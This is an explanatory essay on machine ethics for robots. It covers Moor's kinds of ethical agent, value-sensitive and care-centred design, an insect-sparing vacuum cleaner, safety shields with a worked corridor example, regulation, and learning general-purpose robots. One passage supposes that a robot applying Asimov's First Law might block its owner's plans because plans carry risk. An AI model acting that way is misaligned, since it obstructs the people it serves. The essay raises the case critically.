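# When robots need to make moral decisions, and when careful design is enough

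## How does building values into a robot differ from giving it moral judgement?

Machine ethics, a field shared by philosophers and computer scientists, studies how machines should behave towards people, whereas the older field of computer ethics studies what people do with computers. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) gave machine ethics the practical aim of building the capacity for ethical decisions into computers and robots. By then, robots had begun to move beyond factories, where only trained workers came near them, and were working as couriers in hospitals, guides in museums and vacuum cleaners in homes.

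Engineers can keep a robot's behaviour acceptable by building values into its design. They work out beforehand who could be harmed and how, then add a guard, a speed cap, a forbidden action or a restriction on where the robot may run. The robot obeys these design constraints without weighing moral reasons. Value-sensitive design is a method for doing this thoroughly, in which the makers identify the people a technology affects and what those people value, and build those values into the product before anyone uses it. Engineers can instead try to give the robot moral decision-making, so that it recognises the morally relevant features of a situation, weighs them and acts on the result without a person deciding at that moment. Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, makes much the same distinction between external controls on a robot's actions and a system of internal direction.

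A robot that looks after elderly people will eventually have a patient who refuses to take a tablet. Designers who expect this can program the robot's response, as Yale Scientific explained in a profile of the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach. The robot might offer the tablet again after an hour and then call a nurse. It will do the same for a vitamin pill and a heart drug unless the designers programmed it to treat them differently. A robot with moral judgement would have to work out how much harm the missed dose will do and whether the patient understands that harm, and then decide how much weight to give the refusal against it.

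### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a classification of ethical robots that writers still cite widely. Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor uses "robot" loosely enough to cover software, so the examples include machines that nobody would ordinarily call robots.

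An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give the example of a plain kettle that can burn your hand. The consequences can also be good. Moor mentions Qatar's robot camel jockeys, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. Almost every machine is an ethical impact agent, though Formosa and Ryan point out that this uses the word "agent" loosely, since a kettle does not act in any meaningful sense.

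Designers make an *implicit ethical agent* when they build ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, into a machine. Moor's example is a cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, checks that the account holds enough money, and often limits daily withdrawals. This behaviour is consistent with honesty, but no part of the program represents honesty. Moor calls such built-in responses "designed reflexes". A kettle becomes an implicit ethical agent when its makers add a circuit-breaker that switches it off if it draws too much current. Machines can also have implicit vices, as in Moor's example of a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam.

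An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and uses them to choose what to do. For example, a program that weighs a patient's health against the patient's wishes needs a description of the case in moral terms, such as how much good the treatment would do and how firmly the patient has refused it. It also needs a principle or learned pattern for weighing such considerations against each other, and a procedure for applying it to this patient. Formosa and Ryan compare such an agent with a chess program, which represents the board and the legal moves and calculates a good one. Moor expects explicit agents to find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict, and describes them as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". He leaves open how to build them. Programmers might write a large script of moral knowledge or train a neural network.

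An explicit agent can still act badly. Moor counts Isaac Asimov's fictional robots as explicit agents because they consult three laws before they act. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. Moor points out that a robot that applied this law thoroughly might roam the world preventing accidents, or block its owner's plans because plans usually carry some risk.

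A *full ethical agent* is an explicit ethical agent that also has consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

The argument over robots and moral judgement is about the step from implicit to explicit agents. Formosa and Ryan note that nobody objects to implicit agents such as safe kettles and accurate cash machines. Whether an artificial full ethical agent will ever exist is unknown. Moor thinks that aiming for full agents is aiming too high for now, but that to settle for implicit ones is "to be content with too little". Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who are critics of giving robots moral judgement, want engineers to concentrate on safety, which Formosa and Ryan read as a call to build implicit agents only. The step from implicit to explicit agents changes who settles the moral question, and when.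 The makers of the cash machine settled it before the first customer arrived, whereas the makers of the patient program settle only how the program should reason, and its answer depends on facts it takes in when it is used.

The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is less sharp than the labels suggest. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) define an explicit agent as one that can "represent ethics explicitly" and work from that knowledge, and an implicit agent as one that behaves ethically without any such representation. Formosa and Ryan adopt their wording. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, gives a looser definition. He writes that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and he allows that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

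These two tests can give different results. Formosa and Ryan imagine a self-driving car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest. The car works from the utilitarian principle that the right act is whichever one produces the most happiness overall, and it calculates that hitting fewer people will do so. Formosa and Ryan class it as an explicit agent, though a simplistic one. If the car had only a rule to hit the fewest people, it would swerve the same way, but by the Andersons' test it would be an implicit agent. The two cars would differ in behaviour only if some other fact mattered, such as the people in one lane standing behind a barrier. Given the data, only the car with the utilitarian principle could take the barrier into account. Anyone judging a robot from outside therefore needs to find out which morally relevant facts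 change its behaviour.

### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), place every technology on two scales, ethical sensitivity and autonomy. Ethical sensitivity is how far a system's behaviour responds to morally relevant facts. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing it at the time. (This differs from a patient's autonomy, which is the right to decide about one's own life.) In Yale Scientific's summary, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat has sensitivity to temperature and the autonomy to turn on a furnace. The two scales are independent, as a comparison of four devices shows.

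| Device | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Moor's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | None | None | Ethical impact agent |
| Child safety lock | None | A little, all of it from the design | Implicit ethical agent |
| Autopilot | High | Very little | Implicit ethical agent |
| Medical-ethics advice program | Very little | High | Explicit ethical agent |

Whether a hammer drives a nail or breaks a skull depends entirely on the person holding it. A child safety lock does slightly more, because it responds to whether its user is a small child, which matters morally. But it detects this only as a lack of strength or skill, and it never acts unprompted.

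An autopilot can fly an aircraft for hours without anyone touching the controls, which is more autonomy than most robots have. But it responds only to facts such as height, speed and heading. If a passenger stops breathing, it will hold the same course, and the crew must decide whether to divert. Engineers could make it fly longer, through worse weather and with less supervision, without making it any more ethically sensitive. This kind of autonomy comes from better sensing, planning and control, none of which provides information about consent or need, or a way to weigh them.

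The advice program in the table, MedEthEx, has the opposite profile. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built it for medical ethics, and Formosa and Ryan describe their approach as combining general duties, which the programmers supply, with learning from experts' judgements. Much of what matters morally in a case can therefore change the program's answer, but a doctor then decides what to do.

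Wallach and Allen also distinguished three levels of morality along these scales. A machine has *operational morality* when the moral significance of its actions lies entirely with the people who design and use it. The care robot is at this level if its designers foresaw the refused tablet and programmed the response. A machine has *functional morality* when it can itself assess a moral challenge and respond without direct instructions from a person. Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* says machines need this capacity once designers can no longer predict how they will behave with new inputs. *Full moral agency* is at the far end of both scales, and human beings are the standard for it.

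Functional morality covers a very wide range of systems. Wallach and Allen include both the autopilot and MedEthEx, but the autopilot fits their own definition poorly because it does not assess moral challenges. Moor's scheme classifies the autopilot better, by grouping it with the cash machine. Neither device does all of moral decision-making, since the autopilot acts without recognising anything moral, and MedEthEx weighs moral considerations but leaves the action to a doctor. A robot that had to weigh moral considerations and act on them would need considerable autonomy and moral sensitivity.

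### What counts as an artificial moral agent

An *artificial moral agent* is a machine capable of moral decision-making. Allen and colleagues wanted only ways of getting machines "to act as if they were moral agents". They put off the question of whether a machine could be a genuine moral agent, and disagreed among themselves about whether computers could have minds. They still thought that the aim went beyond ordinary product safety. They argued that nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, and that an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance may be just as blameless. But with a complex machine, the fact that it is blameless does little to protect the people nearby. To minimise harm, the system has to take account of possible harms when it selects its actions.

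Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define artificial moral agents as robots capable of moral reasoning "without the direct real time input from a human user", and add that this reasoning aims to go beyond decisions about safety and security. In a reply to these two critics, Formosa and Ryan quote this definition and offer a fuller one, in which the machine must take in information from its surroundings, make ethical judgements on its own, and act on them in complex and novel situations, again without real-time human input. The underlying criteria (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) come from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders.

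Under both definitions, no human takes part when the machine makes its decision. Formosa and Ryan also require the machine to handle new situations, so a program that reasoned flawlessly through a fixed list of cases could meet van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition but fail Formosa and Ryan's. Formosa and Ryan require action too, but they count giving advice as action, so advisers such as MedEthEx qualify.

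The clause about safety matters more for the argument. Formosa and Ryan also exclude merely safe machines, by reserving the term for Moor's explicit and full agents, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins write the exclusion into their definition. The more of a robot's choices we classify as safety matters, the fewer remain that could require a moral agent. Suppose a care robot can reach a fallen patient only by brushing past another patient who is unsteady on her feet. One engineer will call this a safety problem and another will call it a moral one, and the definition gives them no way to decide who is right.

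Artificial moral agents can also differ widely in the range of situations they can handle. Formosa and Ryan divide explicit agents into domain-specific ones (level 3a) and general-purpose ones (level 3b), with a range of cases in between. They expect moral machines to specialise at first, as robots already do, with one mowing the lawn and another vacuuming the floors. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's Ethical Governor, a system for autonomous weapons, deals with the ethics of war and cannot advise a doctor on how to weigh privacy against a duty of care. A general-purpose agent could handle almost any situation, including moral problems nobody designed it for.

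The car that counts pedestrians is domain-specific, and Formosa and Ryan thought someone could probably already build a very simple version of it. They thought general-purpose moral agents were as far off as artificial intelligence with the full cognitive range of a human being. They made that estimate before general-purpose language models came into wide use, and their distinction between domain-specific and general-purpose agents has held up better than their estimate of timing. The distinction matters when deciding how much moral ability a given robot needs. Wallach observed that systems in fairly constrained contexts may not need fully developed moral faculties, as long as they can handle the ethical decisions that arise there.

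A general-purpose moral agent need not be a "full ethical agent" in Moor's sense. Moor distinguishes full ethical agents by their consciousness, intentionality and free will, not by the range of moral situations they can handle. His explicit agents already make determinations about "a variety of situations". Formosa and Ryan conclude that an explicit agent of complete generality would be functionally equivalent to a full ethical agent, able to act in the same range of situations, but could still lack consciousness. A home robot that had to deal with both someone refusing medication and a stranger at the door would need breadth, but these definitions don't require it to be a full ethical agent.

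Torrance distinguishes moral producers, which have duties towards others, from moral consumers, to which others have duties. A robot without feelings might make decisions about the welfare of many hospital patients, and so count as a producer, even though nobody would owe it any care.

Wallach predicted in 2016 that machines would have to be conscious to make explicit moral judgements in many different contexts, and he may turn out to be right. Moor thought consciousness was unnecessary. A chess program plays well without it, and he thought that in ethics, too, what matters is whether the machine gets the necessary information and processes it acceptably.

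## How much can be settled in the design?

The case for keeping moral judgement out of robots depends on how much their makers can settle beforehand. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed for computer systems in the 1990s, starts from the idea that using a technology promotes some values and damages others. In *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, Van Wynsberghe divides the method into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

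Suppose a company wants to build a robot that brings elderly people their tablets. In the conceptual investigation, its designers work out whom the robot will affect and which values are at stake. Besides serving the patient, the robot changes the nurse's round, sends reports to relatives and may film whoever shares the room. The designers also have to say what they mean by "privacy" and where it conflicts with other values. For example, messaging a patient's daughter about every missed tablet would protect his health but make his life less private.

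In the empirical investigation, the designers interview people in the care home and watch what they do. They might find, unexpectedly, that patients mind the messages to relatives far more than they mind the camera. Once the designers have a prototype, they can see whether people tolerate it or cover its lens.

The technical investigation concerns the machine itself. A camera that can confirm that a patient swallowed a tablet also records the bedroom, whereas a scale under the tray can detect only that the tablet has gone. If the designers choose the scale, they settle the question of filming for every patient, and the robot never has to decide whether it is a bad moment to film. They also accept that the robot cannot tell whether the patient swallowed the tablet or dropped it in the sink. Designers usually go back and forth between the three investigations, since a change to the machine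 can raise a new question about values.

Designers can use this procedure to find values and conflicts, but not to decide which value should take priority. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, van Wynsberghe (2016) accepts the criticism that the values in value-sensitive design lack a normative foundation, meaning that no moral theory explains why they matter or how much. She proposes that designers adopt such a theory. It could be based on duties or consequences, but for robots that look after people she uses care ethics, which starts from the relationships, roles and responsibilities between people.

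### Three ways to lift a patient

Van Wynsberghe opposes giving robots moral judgement, so she has worked out in some detail what designers could do instead. Her care-centred version of the method borrows the care ethicist Joan Tronto's account of caring. Someone notices a need, which takes attentiveness, and then accepts responsibility for meeting it. Someone does the physical work, which takes competence. The person receiving care then responds, and the response shows whether the care met the need. Van Wynsberghe calls this last element reciprocity.

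The designers first describe the practice, including its faults, before the robot is introduced. They record the setting, the task, the people and equipment involved, and how each of Tronto's four elements appears in what people do. Then they describe the robot and the same practice with the robot in it, and compare the two descriptions of the practice.

Van Wynsberghe applied this to lifting a patient out of bed in a nursing home. Nurses there already use a mechanical lift that they operate by remote control. The patient hangs quite high above the floor while the nurse attends to the remote, so they neither touch nor make eye contact. She compared this lift with two robots. RI-MAN, from the Riken institute in Japan, lifts the patient autonomously. HAL, made by Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton that takes part of the weight for the nurse wearing it.

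| | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Nurse's, but divided between patient and remote | Robot's | Shared by nurse and patient |
| Responsibility | Shared by nurse and lift | Robot's | Shared by nurse and robot |
| Competence | Lift handles angle, speed and duration, with no social skill | Robot's | Shared by nurse and robot |
| Reciprocity | Nurse is present and judges when the lift is complete | Robot's | Shared by nurse and patient |

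Van Wynsberghe recommends HAL for hospitals and nursing homes. Patients there need to trust the staff, because those who don't may hide symptoms or refuse medicine, and lifting is one of the times when that trust grows. RI-MAN might still be suitable in a private home. Neither robot makes a moral decision in this scheme. By choosing an exoskeleton, the designers ensure that a nurse will be holding the patient. Their limits on angle, speed and force determine how gently the machine moves, and restricting RI-MAN to private homes would determine which people it lifts.

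The recommendation relies on a claim about trust that the comparison does not test. Van Wynsberghe asks whether patients whom RI-MAN lifts will later trust human carers, but she offers no measurements. She may well be right to worry, but a nurse who chats to the patient before and after the lift could perhaps make up for much of any trust lost.

People also disagree about what lifting is for. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, distinguish goal-directed activities, done for some result outside them, from practice-oriented ones, done largely for their own sake. For one patient, being lifted is a way to get from the bed to the wheelchair, and a safe machine that needs no helper is better than a compassionate nurse. For another, it is one of the day's few moments of human contact. The two authors think both descriptions are legitimate and the disagreement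 may be irreducible, so they would leave the choice to the elderly people themselves, at least at home. In a nursing home, they expect tighter limits on what each patient can ask for. They also warn that economic pressure could leave patients with robots as the only option. On this view, even a good design for a lifting robot cannot settle whether a particular patient should have one.

Some tasks are easier to divide between a robot and a person. Nurses on a children's cancer ward collect urine to test for toxins from chemotherapy, which can pass through a nurse's skin if she has no time to put on protective clothing. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a robot, nicknamed the "wee-bot", that does only the dangerous part. It drives itself to the patient's room and waits until a nurse signals that she is there. It takes the sample from the toilet or a waste container, without attaching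 anything to the child, and brings it out to the nurse. The robot cannot finish the job without her, so a hospital that wanted to save money by sending it alone would have to get it redesigned. This is a good use of a design constraint, because it removes a hazard and also protects the contact between nurse and child from later cost-cutting.

Such choices are easiest to make early. Van Wynsberghe notes that designers who do the analysis at the start can change the whole interface or the robot's level of autonomy. If they do it late, they may only be able to make small adjustments to the hardware or software.

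### LADYBIRD, a vacuum cleaner that spares insects

The care-centred method applies only where a robot enters a practice of caring for someone, and van Wynsberghe requires the recipient to take part intentionally. A milking robot qualifies because the cow walks up to it, but a robot that vacuums a floor doesn't qualify. Floor-cleaning robots still raise small moral questions, and Oliver Bendel, of the FHNW School of Business in Switzerland, has shown how a designer can answer one of them in advance.

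An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up beetles along with breadcrumbs. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a model that would spare ladybirds and some other harmless or useful creatures. Bendel sets out its behaviour as a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Numbered notes at the branches give the makers' reasons, which may be moral or may concern profit and safe operation. He had proposed the same technique in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, with a self-driving car as the example.

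The tree starts with the robot vacuuming. The robot checks whether anything is in its path and, if so, whether it is an animal. Objects that are not alive have a separate branch with other considerations. Bendel mentions elsewhere in the paper that a robot that can classify what it is about to suck up could also save dropped money and jewellery. If the robot finds an animal, it next checks the animal's size. A cat needs no protection because it is far too big for the suction opening to hurt it, but a ladybird is small enough to be sucked in. The robot stops in front of an animal that it should spare and, if necessary, tells the owner, who can carry the animal outside. It might also try to scare the animal away.

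LADYBIRD does suck up spiders, woodlice and flies, because some people vacuum specifically to get rid of them. Bendel admits that this exception contradicts the animal-friendly approach. He calls the moral assumptions "crude and simple" and says that buyers need not share them, because manufacturers can offer different versions and label them.

The machine has to determine the facts, such as whether an object is a ladybird, and this is difficult. Bendel suggests a colour sensor to look for red or yellow, a program to measure the spots and the distances between them, and image recognition to identify the whole animal. He would combine them, since a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. He concludes that a simple moral machine like this is possible "without further ado". Asaro, in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, was less confident. He thought that keeping a vacuum cleaner from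 swallowing jewellery, frightening pets or tripping people would take a great deal of sophisticated design to prevent fairly minor harms. Innovation Toronto lists a ladybird-friendly vacuum cleaner among the prototypes from Bendel's university, so someone has built one. But Bendel's paper contains no error rates, so we can't tell from it how reliably the robot would recognise ladybirds.

Bendel and his readers answered the moral questions before the robot started cleaning. They decided that saving an insect justifies interrupting the cleaning, and that ladybirds, which eat aphids and many people like, matter more than spiders. They also chose how to spare the insect. Bendel considered having the robot collect ladybirds in a separate container, which would let it keep cleaning but might injure them.

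LADYBIRD is an implicit ethical agent by the Andersons' test. The notes on the tree help programmers justify the branches, and a manufacturer could print them in the manual, but the robot never consults them and would behave the same way if they were all deleted. This matters in a case that Bendel raises, a plague of beneficial insects that the household has to act against. His tree leaves out the number of animals, so the robot would stop for the four-hundredth ladybird just as it did for the first. The reason for sparing ladybirds would no longer hold, but the robot could not detect that.

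Some critics say moral machines are bound to fail because they would need an ethics that everyone accepts. Bendel replies that in the house and garden only the morality of the residents and owners counts, and that people can buy the vacuum cleaner that matches theirs, much as they buy fair-trade coffee. This answer works well for a vacuum cleaner, but less well for a robot on a shared hospital ward, where the hospital buys the robot and the patients have to live with that choice.

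### Safety filters

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe discuss a much graver prohibition from Sharkey and Sharkey. We may not want a lifting robot to be able to release a patient over the side of a high balcony, even if a mentally competent patient explicitly asks it to. Engineers can forbid the release, but a ban on only the last action in a sequence can come too late. If the robot has already leaned so far over the rail that it is toppling, the patient will fall even if the robot keeps hold.

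A safety filter, or *shield*, sits between the robot's controller and its motors. It blocks any proposed action after which the robot could no longer be sure of avoiding a forbidden state. The filter needs a list of forbidden states and a model of how the robot moves. Engineers can use these to calculate every state from which the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding a forbidden one.

In a small example of the calculation, a delivery robot is driving down a corridor towards a flight of stairs. The floor is divided into squares, and the robot can travel at 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per second. Each second the controller raises the speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one, and the robot then moves the number of squares given by the new speed. The forbidden state is being on the stairs, which the robot reaches when its distance from them falls to zero.

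The engineers work backwards from the stairs. A robot one square away at speed 2 cannot avoid them, because braking only slows it to speed 1 and it still moves one square. At speed 3, it cannot avoid them from one or two squares away, because it still moves two squares when it brakes. The engineers add these three states to the forbidden list and go through the grid again. This time they add three squares away at speed 3, because braking leaves the robot one square away at speed 2, which is on the list. They check once more and find no new states, so the list is complete.

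| Speed | 1 square away | 2 squares | 3 squares | 4 squares | 5 squares | 6 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Lost | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Suppose the robot is six squares from the stairs at speed 2 and the controller proposes to speed up. The robot would move three squares and end up three squares from the stairs at speed 3. It would not have fallen yet, so a filter that checked only one move ahead would allow the speed-up. The shield blocks the speed-up because the table lists the resulting state as lost. It would let the robot brake, or keep its speed and end up four squares from the stairs at speed 2.

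The shield works regardless of how the controller chooses its proposals. The controller might be a neural network trained by trial and error, and nobody may be able to tell from its internal numbers whether it will accelerate near stairs. As long as every command passes through the shield and the model of the robot's movement is right, this robot will not go down the stairs. Engineers can even retrain the network without recalculating the table. A real arm or vehicle has far too many possible positions for a table, so engineers often use a formula called a *control barrier function* instead. Its value stays at or above zero while the robot can still keep out of the forbidden region, and the filter changes each command only as much as needed to keep the value from falling below zero. Rules for safe following distance between cars use a similar idea.

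The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. Suppose that each attempt to brake independently has a one in a hundred chance of failing and leaving the speed unchanged. A robot four squares away at speed 3 counts as safe in the table, but it now needs three successful attempts in a row to avoid the stairs. Its chance of ending up on them is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. Engineers can build a shield that blocks actions above some level of risk, but someone has to choose the level. Three per cent might be tolerable for a robot carrying towels but would be far too high for one carrying a patient.

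People make the forbidden states harder to define. If the engineers forbid all contact with a patient, no state near a patient is safe, since she can walk into a robot that is standing still. They could assume that patients keep out of the way, but then the guarantee fails whenever one doesn't. Or they could forbid something weaker, such as touching a person while moving faster than a crawl, which means judging that a gentle bump is acceptable. A shield also doesn't ensure that the robot does its work. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the corridor shield, so the designers must decide separately how much the deliveries matter.

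### Law and standards

Safety law requires much the same forethought from manufacturers. In the usual form of hazard analysis, they define what the machine is for, where it will run and who will be near it. They then list the ways it could hurt someone and estimate how severe and how likely each injury would be. They reduce the risks by changing the design if they can, for example with a weaker motor or a rounded edge. Where that is not enough, they add guards and other protective devices, and they rely on warnings only for the risk that remains.

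The analysis has to cover the *intended use* and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use that the makers did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. An example is a child riding on a robot vacuum cleaner.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) makes such an assessment a legal duty. It replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a safety function, such as stopping when a person comes near, depends on machine learning of this kind, the manufacturer cannot certify the system alone and must involve an outside body that the authorities have approved. The phrase clearly covers a system that keeps learning after it is sold. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers a network trained once and then frozen.

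The regulation deals with learning mainly by limiting what the machine may do. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause it to act beyond its defined task and permitted space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The risk assessment must include hazards from intended changes in the machine's behaviour, as far as these hazards are foreseeable when it goes on the market. Manufacturers can therefore sell a robot that learns, provided they can say beforehand how its behaviour may change.

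ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, applies hazard analysis to personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, machines that carry people, and physical assistants, including exoskeletons like HAL. It treats a robot's wrong decisions as a hazard and requires makers to ensure that they do not create an unacceptable risk of harm. If a servant robot might bring the wrong cup, its makers could improve its recognition of cups, or they could keep it away from any cupboard that contains bleach, which would protect the user even when the robot chooses badly.

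Hazard analysis deals mostly with injury and does little to address a patient's privacy or loneliness. IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021, covers a wider range of values and resembles value-sensitive design written as a management procedure. A company that follows it studies where its system will operate, asks the people the system will affect how it could help or harm them, and ranks the values that emerge. It then turns those values into requirements that engineers can build and check. The standard prescribes these steps but leaves the ranking to the company, so two manufacturers could both comply and still build robots that respond quite differently when a patient refuses a tablet.

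### What the makers must know beforehand

All these methods assume that the makers can identify the situations that matter and rank the values at stake before the robot encounters anyone. The corridor is an easy case because the engineers can list every combination of distance and speed, and everyone agrees that the robot should stay off the stairs.

Asaro describes a harder case, a robot that dispenses drugs in a hospital. Normally it can serve people in the order they arrive, but if a drug runs short in an epidemic, the hospital may want it to compare how badly each patient needs the drug. The designers can foresee the shortage and build in the hospital's existing policy. Asaro points out that this also builds in the policy's moral choices, and reasonable people often disagree about what a fair distribution is. He treats such a robot much like an institution that adopts and enforces a rule.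 A built-in rule has an advantage over a machine that works out its own answer, because people can challenge the rule and hold the hospital and the manufacturer to account for it. But the robot will apply the rule to every patient, even one whose circumstances would have made the people who wrote it hesitate.

Even makers who consult everyone may not get a single ranking to build in. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) argues that care-centred design has remained a theoretical model without practical tools for engineers, and tries to supply some. Engineers who took part said the tools helped them turn what they already half knew into a formal process. In Landuyt's comparative evaluations with 20 people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, identical robot behaviour drew different value judgements in different care settings.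 The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the result fits van Wynsberghe's emphasis on context. If the settings are few and stable, the makers can produce a version for each. A robot that moves between settings during the day would need to detect which one it is in, and its makers would need to have foreseen every setting it might enter.

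## Do fixed constraints fail as robots become more autonomous and their behaviour more varied?

Designers who must foresee every setting a robot might enter have a harder job if the robot also learns, takes on new tasks and accepts spoken requests. Many machine ethicists conclude that such a robot needs moral competence of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, set out this argument from complexity before rejecting it. According to the argument, robots are becoming so complex that engineers cannot know what they will do in new situations, and so cannot identify the morally difficult situations beforehand and program a response to each one. The robot therefore needs moral competence to govern its own unpredictable behaviour.

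A robot's behaviour can vary because of its surroundings, what it has learned, the range of its tasks or the way people instruct it, and each of these sources of complexity affects fixed constraints differently.

### Four sources of variability

Even a simple robot can do harm in open surroundings, where it may meet people and objects its designers didn't anticipate. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz describes two hypothetical accidents that he considers plausible. In one, a cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, the robot starts moving, and the cat leaps off in fright and sprains its ankle. In the other, a warehouse robot detects a worker nearby and stops abruptly, so the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it.

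The warehouse accident is the more awkward one for safety engineers because the constraint worked as they intended. They had treated stopping as harmless, but it caused the injury. Neither robot could detect that it had hurt anyone, so neither could learn to avoid doing it again.

A robot may also keep learning after it is sold, which Scheutz thinks leaves designers with even less control. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for controlling robots, published a method for improving its models on real tasks by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In October 2026 the company opened a trial service that lets customers retrain its models on their own data and run them on their own robots, so a customer may be the last person to change a robot's behaviour. Learning can also be very quick. *A Robot Thought to Use a Banana Instead of a Brush*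 (Fokin, 2026), a report for the Russian science site N + 1, describes a robot whose model had learned an action from a single demonstration.

Some constraints, including the corridor shield, still work as robots become more autonomous and their behaviour more varied. Constraints that name particular objects are weaker, since a rule about brushes does not cover a banana. Retraining can also make what the makers learned by watching the robot out of date. They might test it for a month and see that it always goes round a sleeping patient's bed instead of reaching across it. If the robot picked up this behaviour from its training data and no constraint requires it, retraining on new data could change it.

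The range of tasks matters because a hazard analysis starts from what the machine is for, and the makers of a general-purpose robot may not fully know. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model that can make espresso, fold laundry, take out a bin bag and peel vegetables without extra training for any of them. One part of the system turns a request such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller steps such as "open the fridge door". Another generates pictures of how the scene should look after each step. The main model uses the step, the pictures and the view from the robot's cameras to produce the next short stretch of movement.

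The system can also attempt jobs that nobody has shown it, and in two cases its makers discovered what it could do by trying it. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts, and did much better when someone talked it through the steps. After several rounds of coaching, the engineers used those instructions to train the part that generates steps, so that the robot could work alone. They then searched the training data for where the model had learned about air fryers, and found two recordings of a robot closing one and some material from a public dataset. The company was also surprised that the model could fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, because it had no recordings of those arms folding laundry.

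Such robots still fail often. The Chinese company X Square Robot reported that its model WALL-OSS-1.0 completed 55.1 per cent of 312 tasks on real robots, with no demonstration or adjustment for any particular task. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) cautions that nobody independent has checked the figure, and that it does not give the chance of success in an ordinary home. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) claims more broadly that the company's model Dream-1 can control unfamiliar robots in unfamiliar places on tasks it was never shown. Failure doesn't make a robot easier to constrain, because the designers of a robot that may attempt almost anything also have to think about what it leaves behind when it gives up halfway, such as a hot air fryer with the basket hanging out.

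People can now give many of these robots instructions in ordinary language. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces this to RT-2, a model Google announced in July 2023. Researchers put a can on a counter with photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. She had never appeared in its robot data, but the robot succeeded because the model had learned who she was from the internet. In 2026, Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7 followed open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had not encountered before. X Square Robot (2026) showed two robots in Beijing that responded to spoken requests to tidy up, fetch things, water plants and clean out cat litter. The company had begun placing robots with households in May.

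A model can control a robot without being designed for robotics. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams found the results after five attempts astonishingly good.

People can use ordinary language to give a robot purposes that its makers never considered. Suppose someone tells a home robot to crush two tablets into an old woman's tea. This could be a kindness, if she finds tablets hard to swallow and has agreed to it, or it could be an attempt to drug her. The robot's movements would be the same either way. Designers could make the robot refuse any request that mentions hiding medicine. But someone could still tell it, one step at a time, to open the cupboard, take out the brown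 bottle, crush two tablets and stir the powder into the cup. No sensible list of forbidden actions would include any of those steps.

### Counting the situations

Simple arithmetic suggests that designers can't keep up with the number of situations a robot might face. Suppose they describe each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is awake, whether a tablet is due and whether there is a visitor. Each feature doubles the number of possible situations, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Ten more features multiply that by 1,024, which gives more than a billion. An engineer who considered one situation per second without a break would need about 12 days for 20 features and 34 years for 30.

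These numbers are weak evidence, because nobody writes a separate instruction for each situation. If one of the 20 features is whether someone is using the bathroom, a rule against entering an occupied bathroom applies in half of all the situations, or 524,288, whatever the other 19 features are. If only three features affect what the robot ought to do, there are eight cases to think about, and adding ten irrelevant features doesn't change that. A cash machine works in a wide variety of situations because it can ignore almost everything about them.

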